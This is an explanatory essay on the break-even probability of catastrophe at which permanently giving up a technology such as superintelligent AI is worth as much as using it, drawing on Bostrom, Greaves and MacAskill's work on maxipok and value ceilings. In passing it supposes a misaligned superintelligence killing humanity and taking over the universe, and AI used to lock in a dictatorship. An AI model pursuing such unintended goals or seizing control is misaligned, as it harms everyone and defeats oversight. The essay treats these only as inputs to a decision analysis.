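# Break-even catastrophe probability for giving up a technology forever when the stakes are cosmic

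## The choice and the break-even formula

Some technologies could do enormous good but could also cause a disaster from which nobody recovers. The break-even catastrophe probability of such a technology is the chance of disaster at which using it and giving it up forever are worth the same. Using the technology is the better bet only if the chance of disaster is lower than that. People make the same kind of comparison when they decide whether to have a risky operation, but the stakes here are far larger. Success might let humanity's descendants settle every galaxy that a ship from Earth could ever reach, and failure might leave those galaxies empty or full of something worse than nothing.

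The main case is superintelligent AI. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines this as a system that can rapidly learn to far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might quickly do centuries' worth of engineering, including the work needed to settle other stars. It might also be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend and would reject. A misaligned AI with those abilities could kill everyone and then spread across the universe. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because, as Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. The relevant probability is therefore that of catastrophe by any route, including misuse.

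### Relinquishment

The word "relinquishment" entered the debate through Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves. Small groups might also be able to build such products without the rare materials and large facilities that a nuclear programme needs.

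Joy proposed relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after rejecting two alternatives. One was to leave Earth quickly by sending out von Neumann probes (machines that travel between stars and build copies of themselves), but he suspected that people's troubles would go with them. The other was to build defensive shields, which he expected to be at least as dangerous as the threats. His best precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that technologies with large commercial markets would be harder to police than weapons. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic.

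Permanent relinquishment here means deciding never to develop or use a technology. Joy used "relinquishment" a little more loosely, since he also applied it to a postwar American plan for nations to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. That plan would have transferred the work but kept the technology in use.

Few proposals go that far. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced one that does, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause other advanced AI only until a regulator has set safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported legislation with the same aim in the United Kingdom. *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (TechRadar) reported that Sanders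 intends to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January.

Other proposed bans include conditions for lifting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It came out in October 2025, and its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty of unlimited duration. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), reads them as hoping to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Delay is a third option that needs its own calculation, and the simplest break-even formula leaves it out.

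Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy found neither figure encouraging, but he never named a risk he would have accepted, and his essay gives no way to calculate one. Whether 30 percent is too high depends on what people get in the other 70 percent of cases, and on what they would have had if they had not taken the risk.

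### Four concepts

Expected value is the standard tool for comparing a gamble with a sure thing. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that an expected value always depends on a particular set of probabilities, and that there is more than one set to choose from. They could be one person's actual degrees of belief, objective chances, or the probabilities that the available evidence supports. The last of these seems the most useful for a decision about a technology that nobody has yet used. The probability of catastrophe can then change as evidence comes in, even if nothing about the technology changes.

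An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it didn't kill everyone. Greaves considers several more precise definitions. The one she prefers is roughly that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that "large" might mean 90 percent, though 50 percent would also be reasonable. She measures this fraction against the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

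Under this definition, an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. If the AIs that replaced humanity were intelligent and sentient and their lives went well, most of the value might survive. Greaves adds that even an AI with no feelings might create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. Giving up a technology forever, however, might itself be an existential catastrophe. If doing so confined humanity to one planet when it could have had billions, the loss could easily exceed 90 percent. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, therefore does not automatically favour a ban. In the formula below, "catastrophe" means only the disaster that using the technology might cause.

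The last two concepts are views about whose interests count. The person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, counts only people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we decide now. A settled universe would contain mostly future people, so the cosmic stakes arise on the impersonal view. It is harder to explain on person-affecting views why extinction would be so bad, and Greaves describes their implications for extinction as unclear.

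### Deriving the threshold

Put zero at an empty universe, one in which Earth-originating life has ended and has left nothing of value or disvalue behind. Then let

- S be the value of success, if people use the technology and it goes well;
- R be the value of permanent relinquishment;
- M be the value of catastrophe, if people use the technology and it goes badly;
- p be the probability of catastrophe, given that people use it.

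Using the technology gives S with probability 1 − p and M with probability p. Giving it up gives R. Using it is therefore the better bet when

(1 − p)S + pM > R.

The left-hand side equals S − p(S − M), so the condition becomes p(S − M) < S − R. Dividing by S − M, which is positive as long as success is better than catastrophe, gives p < (S − R)/(S − M). The break-even probability is

p* = (S − R)/(S − M).

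The numerator is how much better success would be than the safe option, and the denominator is how much better success would be than catastrophe. In terms of odds, the break-even point is p*/(1 − p*) = (S − R)/(R − M), so the odds of catastrophe equal the possible gain divided by the possible loss. If success would add three times as much as catastrophe would take away, the break-even odds are three to one, or a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

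Only the relative sizes of these gaps affect p*, so doubling all three values, or adding the same amount to each, leaves it unchanged. The zero point is therefore chosen for convenience, so that M = 0 means catastrophe leaves nothing behind and a negative M means it leaves something worse than nothing.

It also follows that a ranking of outcomes alone does not fix a threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its own future. That statement ranks R above M for one kind of catastrophe, but somebody could agree with it whether they put the break-even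 probability at 1 percent or 99 percent.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and compares, in years of life, launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that failure kills everyone at once. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. So S = 1,400, R = 40 and M = 0, and the formula gives a break-even probability of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

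His general version also allows for changes in quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case, then R = q₀/m₀ and S = q₁/m₁, and the threshold is 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

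The 97 percent figure excludes the future generations whom extinction would prevent, because the person-affecting view leaves them out by design. On the impersonal view, the formula has the same form, but R includes the generations who would have lived without the technology, so their loss is already counted as part of the harm of catastrophe.

### What the formula gives

Setting S = 1 makes R and M fractions, or multiples, of the value of success.

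| R | M | p* | An example of what this could describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | almost 100% | Without the technology, humanity stays on Earth; catastrophe leaves nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Relinquishment keeps half the value of success |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1% | Relinquishment keeps nearly all of it |
| near 0 | −1 | 50% | Catastrophe is as bad as success is good |
| near 0 | −9 | 10% | Catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good |

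People tend to balk at the top row. If a settled universe is worth a billion times as much as everything humanity could do on Earth, the formula favors the technology even at a 99 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of its premises. They might argue that value doesn't keep growing with the number of galaxies, that humanity would reach those galaxies even without the technology, that the catastrophe would be much worse than an empty universe, or that expected value is the wrong guide to a gamble like this one.

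The table leaves out two corner cases. In the first, M is at least as large as R, so catastrophe is no worse than giving up, and no probability of catastrophe justifies relinquishment. For example, suppose R = 0.001 and M = 0.2 because the AIs that took over went on to have lives worth a fifth of what success would have brought. The formula then gives about 125 percent, which no probability can exceed, so even a certain takeover would be better than staying on Earth. "Catastrophe" is a poor word for this outcome, which might not meet Greaves's definition, but someone who expects AI successors to flourish could be in this position.

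If R is instead at least as large as S, the likelihood of catastrophe again makes no difference to the choice. No probability is low enough to justify using the technology, because even guaranteed success would be no better than giving it up. Joy came close to this view of mind downloading. He doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be human in any sense we would recognise. A reader who fully shares that doubt has no reason to accept any risk for the sake of downloading.

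In practice nobody knows S, R or M, so the formula should be applied to the expected value of each. Someone who thinks humanity has an even chance of reaching the stars without the technology can set R at about 0.5 and read off the second row. Averaging the thresholds instead can badly understate how much a moderate chance of a horrible outcome lowers the answer. If R is near 0 and M is equally likely to be 0 or −9, the two thresholds are about 100 and 10 percent, which average 55 percent. But the expected value of M is −4.5, so the correct threshold is 1/5.5, or about 18 percent.

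### The value of giving up

When the stakes are cosmic, R depends mainly on whether a civilization without the technology could still leave Earth and settle other stars. If it could, R may be close to S, and then even a small risk of catastrophe is enough to justify giving the technology up. Otherwise, R may be a tiny fraction of S. R is an input to the formula, so it has to be estimated separately.

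How much R shrinks also depends on how much people give up. Joy wanted to relinquish self-replicating robots, which include von Neumann probes, so his proposal would rule out one of the main ways of settling the galaxy. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow the probes, if human engineers could ever design them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Sanders and Casar, is somewhere in between. It defines artificial superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than Nielsen's "far better", so the bill would ban more of the tools that a spacefaring civilization might want. R also has to account for every other danger that humanity would face without the technology. Bostrom expects the existential risk on that path to grow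 as other powerful technologies arrive, and even a small yearly risk adds up over a long enough time.

The risk that somebody will break the ban, which leads some to call relinquishment unrealistic, does not by itself change p*. If a ban holds with probability k, and its failure leads someone to use the technology with the same chance p of catastrophe, the ban is worth kR + (1 − k)U, where U is the expected value of using the technology. This is less than U exactly when R is less than U, so p* does not depend on k. An imperfect ban gains less than a perfect one, but it is worth having in the same cases. The result changes if the people who break bans are more reckless than those who would otherwise have gone first, which seems quite likely and would make the ban less attractive.

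Each symbol has to be estimated from different kinds of evidence and argument. Cosmologists can estimate how much of the universe is within reach and whether other civilizations might already have claimed it, while moral philosophers argue over how much that space and energy would add to S. Estimates of R come mostly from models of yearly risk, the fossil record of extinctions and estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable. For people alive today, economists' figures for the value of a longer life help to compare R with S. M depends on what a misaligned AI would do with the universe and whether anything in it would be capable of happiness or suffering. Estimates of p come from surveys and forecasts, because the experiment can't be repeated. Decision theorists also ask whether expected value should guide a gamble on this scale at all.

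## Moral arguments from astronomical stakes

The idea that success could be worth vastly more than anything possible on Earth owes much to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper about delay. The paper starts from the fact that stars are burning now and nobody is using their energy. An advanced civilization could use it to support lives worth living, so every year of delay means that people who could have lived never will.

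To estimate the loss from delay, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Computers around all the stars could therefore simulate 10³⁸ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gives a biological version for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. Ten billion humans around each star would make 10²³ people, and the loss would still exceed 10¹³ lives per second.

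People who aren't utilitarians can also care about these numbers. The argument needs a view on which a person's welfare doesn't count for less when many others are also happy or when it comes later. Bostrom thinks even this is stricter than necessary, since it's enough if some significant part of what matters adds up this way. He also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption about a civilization able to settle a supercluster.

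Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare, should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. If a settled universe produced value at a steady rate for one billion years, a one-percentage-point risk of losing it all would reduce expected value as much as a 10-million-year delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he considers a one-point cut in existential risk worth more than 10 million years of delay.

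Bostrom's answer is different for person-affecting utilitarians. They lose the benefits of a settled universe if humanity goes extinct or if everyone now alive dies of old age first. They have to balance these two dangers, and the same trade-off is behind his much later 97 percent threshold.

### Maxipok and the threshold

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* condenses the impersonal argument into maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, and estimates how many people the future could contain. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, it could hold about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A settled cosmos in which minds run on computers could hold at least 10⁵² such lives.

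Suppose that value is proportional to the number of lives, that permanent relinquishment confines humanity to Earth and that catastrophe leaves nothing. Then S = 10⁵², R = 10¹⁶ and M = 0, and the formula gives

p* = (10⁵² − 10¹⁶)/10⁵² = 1 − 10⁻³⁶.

The technology would be the better bet even if its chance of going well were only slightly above 10⁻³⁶, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 120 times in a row. Leaving out digital minds makes little practical difference. In the 2003 biological estimate, 10²³ people live around the supercluster's stars, compared with about 10¹⁰ on Earth. If both populations last equally long, the break-even catastrophe probability p* is 1 − 10⁻¹³.

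This result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity cannot settle the cosmos without the technology. Let q be the chance that it can and does. R is then about qS, and p* is about 1 − q. If q is one in a thousand, the threshold drops to 99.9 percent, and it no longer matters whether the cosmos could hold 10³² people or 10⁵². Anyone defending a threshold extremely close to 100 percent therefore has to be extremely confident that the technology is the only way off Earth. They also have to expect humanity to survive long enough to fill the cosmos, which the philosopher David Thorstad disputes, and accept a gamble that will almost certainly fail if the prize is large enough, a position known as fanaticism.

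### Why maxipok favours delay

The figure 1 − 10⁻³⁶ applies only to the choice between using the technology and never using it, so it doesn't justify building superintelligence tomorrow. Suppose that using it now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a century of safety research would reduce this to 19 percent. If value accrues steadily over a billion years, waiting loses about one ten-millionth of S, while the lower risk gains a hundredth of S, about 100,000 times as much. Waiting would still be better if the research reduced the risk by only one in a million, so long as the extra century didn't add a comparable danger.

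If humanity can't leave Earth without the technology, a 1 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent is about as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. Permanent relinquishment would then keep only one part in 10³⁶ of humanity's potential, so it would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Maxipok therefore supports a very long pause but also gives a strong reason to make sure that the pause can end.

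Maxipok gives odd results when relinquishment would keep a moderate share of the value. With Greaves's 90 percent cut-off, a safe ban that reduced the future's expected value by 80 percent would still count as an "OK outcome". Maxipok would therefore rank it above a technology with a 1 percent risk of extinction, although the formula favors such a ban only when the risk exceeds 80 percent. A ban that reduced expected value by 95 percent would count as a catastrophe, so maxipok would rank it below the technology even at a 99 percent risk, although the formula favors this ban at any risk above 95 percent. The rule is a good guide only if few of the possible outcomes fall in this middle range.

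### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, made a more general version of this complaint. An enormous future makes every lasting change important, not only the prevention of extinction. He calls such changes "trajectory changes", and past examples he gives include the framing of the US Constitution and the writings of Karl Marx. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme case. Beckstead found Bostrom's reasons for ranking existential risk reduction above faster technological development plausible. But he found no argument that reducing existential risk does more good than other trajectory changes, since that also depends on how easy each is to bring about and how many people are already trying.

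In a reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom said that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He noted that extinction is all or nothing, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible path over time. But he accepted that factors such as global values and coordination could improve or worsen the long-term outcome by degrees.

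Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for the research organisation Forethought, turned this exchange into a precise dispute. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone wastes the time or money they could have spent on the action, and let K₀ be the expected value of the future if catastrophe doesn't happen. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if they take the action. Setting the value of catastrophe at zero, the action adds P₁K₁ − P₀K₀, which equals

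(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second trajectory impact, because it comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe doesn't happen.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, even though its existential impact of +0.01 and trajectory impact of −0.05 add up to a loss of 4 percent of the value of a good future.

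The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion. The government is the safe option, so R = 0.95, S = 1 and M = 0, and the threshold is 5 percent, well above the 1 percent risk. The example is also directly relevant to relinquishment, because a permanent ban on a technology might need equally intrusive enforcement. If it did, we would have to subtract the loss of freedom and diversity from R.

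MacAskill and Assadi also restate maxipok as the falsifiable claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. They say this would follow from Dichotomy, given some modest assumptions. Dichotomy, stated precisely, holds that the possible values of the difference that life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe form one cluster near zero and another at some high level, with very little probability in between, and that no action can move an outcome outside the two clusters. The assumptions are that people can change the total probability of the low cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with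 the gap between them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page collecting his Effective Altruism Forum posts, objects that this makes maxipok too easy a target. He argues that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be false and should be judged by whether it gives better guidance than other simple rules. That seems right as a defence of maxipok for everyday use. But anyone calculating a threshold still needs to know whether intermediate futures are likely, because they affect S and R directly.

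### Convergence and the best use of resources

One reason to expect two clusters is that decent societies may keep improving. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that pass close enough and lets others escape. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90 percent.

Growing wealth might drive this convergence. People's wish for personal comforts could level off as they get richer, while their wish to do good might not. If so, very rich people with even a weak moral motive would eventually spend nearly all their money on doing good. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes never level off. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.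 Even people who spend everything on their moral beliefs might be wrong about what is good and use their galaxies to build temples. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.

These cases show that convergence isn't inevitable, but not how likely it is. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who want to do whatever is right, without being sure what that is, would tend to agree once they had pooled their information. This could produce a cluster of similar futures, but it would be the high-value cluster that Dichotomy requires only if these people agreed on the right answer and were in charge.

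The other reason is that the best use of resources might be far better than nearly any other use people are likely to choose. For instance, if the best use of a joule of energy is to create a certain kind of joy, a civilization that creates art or ordinary happiness might produce less than a thousandth as much value. Almost every future would then be either nearly ideal or nearly worthless by comparison.

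There is little evidence on how much better experiences could be than the best human ones. MacAskill and Assadi cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the range is very wide. Against that, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. They also ask whether readers would give up ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of their lives for a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, if they would otherwise get ten years that are neither good nor bad overall. They think refusing is at least reasonable, which would suggest that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best human ones. But people didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so human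 preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems about right. They also reject a defence of Dichotomy based on bounded value.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their stronger objection is that different groups may end up owning different parts of space, and it applies however good the best use is. If those aiming at the best use control 30 percent of the resources and everyone else creates almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 percent of the best one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the same summary in newsletter form, notes that value then varies continuously with each group's share. Individuals could also divide their budgets between moral and selfish uses, with similar results.

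Another comment on *Against Maxipok* argues instead that if there are vast numbers of independent groups, their differences will tend to average out, so most futures will have similar total value and the main priority will be to survive until the division. This might justify the practical advice to focus on preventing extinction. But it wouldn't bring the average anywhere near the value of the best possible future, and a threshold based on that future would still be too high whenever R is a sizeable share of S. The groups also might not be independent. If they all descend from a few governments or companies that got to space first, they could share the same mistakes.

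MacAskill and Assadi then argue that someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should expect a mixture of the two, which puts plenty of probability on outcomes of middling value. They admit that this argument is too simple. If the best futures would be far more valuable on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the expected value even if they were unlikely.

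Whether this happens depends on how to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. One approach assumes that all theories agree on how bad some ordinary harm is, such as a stubbed toe. A theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than typical uses would then have much more at stake than one on which it is ten times better. But by the same reasoning, a theory with a ratio of 100,000 would count for more still, and one with a ratio of ten billion even more, unless the theories' probabilities fell as fast as their ratios rose. MacAskill and Assadi see no good reason for such a steep decline. Expected value would then have no finite limit, which they take as a sign that the method gives extreme theories too much weight. Their reply weakens this defence of Dichotomy, but it also leaves no reliable way to calculate S across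 rival theories.

Cotton-Barratt's comments include a more modest version of Dichotomy that avoids some of these problems. He suspects that most lock-ins that predictably move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would have been otherwise. Most mediocre futures would then count as existential catastrophes, with a few exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between good and bad owners. This is plausible, but it makes p much larger than the probability of extinction or AI takeover, because p must now include every way of ending up with disappointing values after using the technology.

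### Whether smaller changes would last

Maxipok could hold without Dichotomy if the effects of every change other than extinction eventually faded. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a different rule, that of maximising the chance that human-originating civilization survives. Under that rule, civilization would count as surviving even if a misaligned AI killed everyone and carried on building. If the effects of the AI's values also faded in the long run, M would be close to S, and the break-even probability could be above 100 percent.

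MacAskill and Assadi think some effects of present events could last. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. Control of territory could also last if the distances between stars make each system easy to defend. A dictator who holds power for only ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then use AI to stay in power permanently. MacAskill and Assadi consider such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. A forum comment on *Against Maxipok* argues that an AI with fixed goals could still drift as new evidence changed its beliefs and even the meaning of its concepts. Nobody has seen an AI run an institution for even a century, so it seems premature to be confident that a lock-in would or wouldn't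 last.

### The threshold when successes are unequal

If futures vary continuously, nobody can say where success stops and catastrophe begins without choosing a cut-off. Suppose that using a technology has a 10 percent chance of extinction, worth 0, a 30 percent chance of a mediocre locked-in future, worth 0.2, and a 60 percent chance of the best future, worth 1. Its expected value is 0.66. Suppose also that relinquishment is worth 0.7, perhaps because humanity has a 70 percent chance of reaching the best future without the technology. Relinquishment is then slightly better. The mediocre future could go on either side of the line:

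| How the mediocre future counts | p | S | M | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a success | 10% | 0.73 | 0 | 4.5% |
| As a catastrophe | 40% | 1 | 0.15 | 35% |

Both rows correctly favour relinquishment because p is above p* in each, although the thresholds are far apart. But someone who mixes the two, by imagining the best future when estimating S and only extinction when estimating p, will set S = 1 and M = 0, get a threshold of 30 percent, compare it with a 10 percent risk and choose the technology. To avoid this mistake, S has to be a probability-weighted average over all the outcomes that count as success. A forecast of "the probability of catastrophe" is of little use without a definition of catastrophe.

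The averages matter less when R is tiny. If the average success were worth only 1 percent of the best one, a threshold of 1 − 10⁻³⁶ would become 1 − 10⁻³⁴, which changes nothing in practice. They matter much more if humanity might settle the cosmos either way. Let K_S be the average value of a settled cosmos that people reach by using the technology successfully, and K_R its average value if they get there without it. When M = 0 and staying on Earth is worth almost nothing by comparison, the threshold is

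p* = 1 − qK_R/K_S.

Under Dichotomy the two averages are nearly equal, so the threshold depends only on q, and an even chance makes it 50 percent, as before. But a slower route might leave more time for moral reflection and spread power more widely. If this made K_R 0.6 while K_S was 0.4, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. If K_R were 0.8, the threshold would be zero. The slower route could also give a dictatorship time to entrench itself. K_R might then be below K_S, which would raise the threshold above 50 percent.

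## Arguments about diminishing returns to cosmic resources

If giving up a technology keeps humanity in one star system forever, the threshold depends on how much of the achievable value fits into one system. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives roughly 10²² as the number of systems within reach. If the last of these would add as much value as the first, staying in one system loses almost everything, but if one flourishing system is already close to the best possible outcome, staying loses very little and there is no good reason to take a large risk.

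### Three curves

Let x be the number of star systems that a civilization uses well, and V(x) the value it achieves. Suppose success means x = 10²², relinquishment means x = 1, and catastrophe leaves nothing. Then S = V(10²²), R = V(1) and M = 0, so the break-even probability is p* = 1 − R/S.

The simplest curve is a straight line, V(x) = x, where every system adds the same value. A power law, V(x) = x^a with a between 0 and 1, has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Every tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by 10^a, which is 1.26 if a = 0.1 and 1.02 if a = 0.01. A saturating curve, V(x) = x/(x + K), has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at K systems. (This K is unrelated to the averages K_S and K_R above.) As long as K is far below 10²², p* is about K/(1 + K).

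| V(x) | R/S | p* |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10⁻²² | 1 − 10⁻²² |
| x^0.1 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| x^0.01 | 60% | 40% |
| x/(x + 1,000) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 50% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | 99% | 1% |

Diminishing returns don't lower the break-even probability p* much unless they are extreme. If value rose with the square root of resources, one star system would still provide only 10⁻¹¹ of the total value. Under a power law, p* would fall to 50 percent only with an exponent of about 0.014, which makes the curve almost flat.

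The number of stars matters less as the curve gets flatter. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Using that range would raise R/S to between 1 and 1.6 percent with an exponent of 0.1, but would not visibly change the saturating rows.

The definition of using a star system well matters much more. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, computers around one star could run about 10²⁵ people, whereas a biological civilization might have 10¹¹. If V depends on the number of happy people, and K is 0.01 of a star system full of computers, then the biological civilization keeps about one part in 10¹² of the achievable value instead of 99 percent. The table avoids this problem by setting x = 1 to whatever people could make of the solar system without the technology, so a low K has to be low relative to that amount.

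### The case for a ceiling

MacAskill and Assadi's main example in *Beyond Existential Risk* is a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy and free. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. They report the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify trading this one for a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

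Many people would probably share that intuition, but it limits the threshold only weakly. It implies that Common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best future, so K could be as high as 999 and p* as high as 99.9 percent. The intuition requires a ceiling only because it covers every possible future, including ones far too large for the reachable universe. With 10²² systems in reach, someone whose values follow a power law with an exponent below about 0.136 would also refuse, even without a ceiling.

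People who find a ceiling on value attractive usually have a lower one in mind. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to define amounts of value. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between the first future and near-term extinction is better than having the second for certain. Anyone who would refuse to stake Common-sense utopia on such a coin flip, however good the alternative, therefore has a K below 1.

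It is also generous to assume that giving up the technology would lead to common-sense utopia. If people who gave it up had a 60 percent chance of reaching that utopia and would otherwise die out, R would be about 0.59 even with K = 0.01, and the threshold would be about 41 percent instead of 1 percent.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues for a ceiling from the value of variety rather than from refused gambles. MacAskill thinks it would be a tremendous loss if the universe endlessly repeated the single best experience and left out a slightly less wonderful one, such as falling in love, even if total welfare were as high as possible.

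He pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, each with a small lamp above it. A good experience adds current to its own lamp and those nearby, and each extra unit of current adds less light than the last. In his toy version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell with x units of current has brightness x/(x + 1). A universe full of copies of one excellent life can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a varied universe can approach 9. No future can be better than a fully lit wheel, whose value is V_max. A guaranteed good outcome B, with value V(B), therefore beats any gamble that offers something better with probability below V(B)/V_max and nothing otherwise.

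This explains why there might be a ceiling but not why it would be low. By default, MacAskill assumes that each experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel and that returns stay roughly linear until there are many near-copies. If there are enough different kinds of good experience, lighting the wheel could take far more than one star system. A civilization that had given up digital minds might also never light large parts of the wheel, which would lower R further.

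A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why the limit should be a hard ceiling rather than a logarithm, which flattens but never stops rising. If V(x) = ln(1 + x/K) and K = 0.01, one system keeps about 8 percent of the value, so the threshold is 92 percent. With the saturating curve and the same K, the threshold is 1 percent. The two curves are nearly identical for values of x well below K, so we can't use judgments about small populations to choose between them.

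### The case for counting every system

For total utilitarians, the straight line is correct if each system supports equally good lives. With K = 1, the first system is worth 0.5 and the last about 10⁻⁴⁴. But people in the last system would enjoy their lives just as much as those in the first, and might not know how many others existed, so it is hard to say why their happiness would matter so much less.

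The intuition about Common-sense utopia might then be a failure to grasp scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people already living in a good society gain nothing when it gets bigger, so they may never notice that its smallness is a moral failing. They also compare utopias to the hedonic treadmill, on which people expect one more improvement to make life nearly perfect but want more once they have it. If people adjusted to Common-sense utopia in the same way, they might decide it was much further from the ceiling than it had seemed.

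A more theoretical objection is that views with a ceiling violate separability, the principle that the value of what we do doesn't depend on how well things go for people we can't affect. Suppose K = 1 and 99 flourishing alien systems exist out of our reach. A human civilization in one system would raise the total from 0.99 to about 0.9901, a gain of about 0.0001. Without the aliens, the same human lives would add 0.5.

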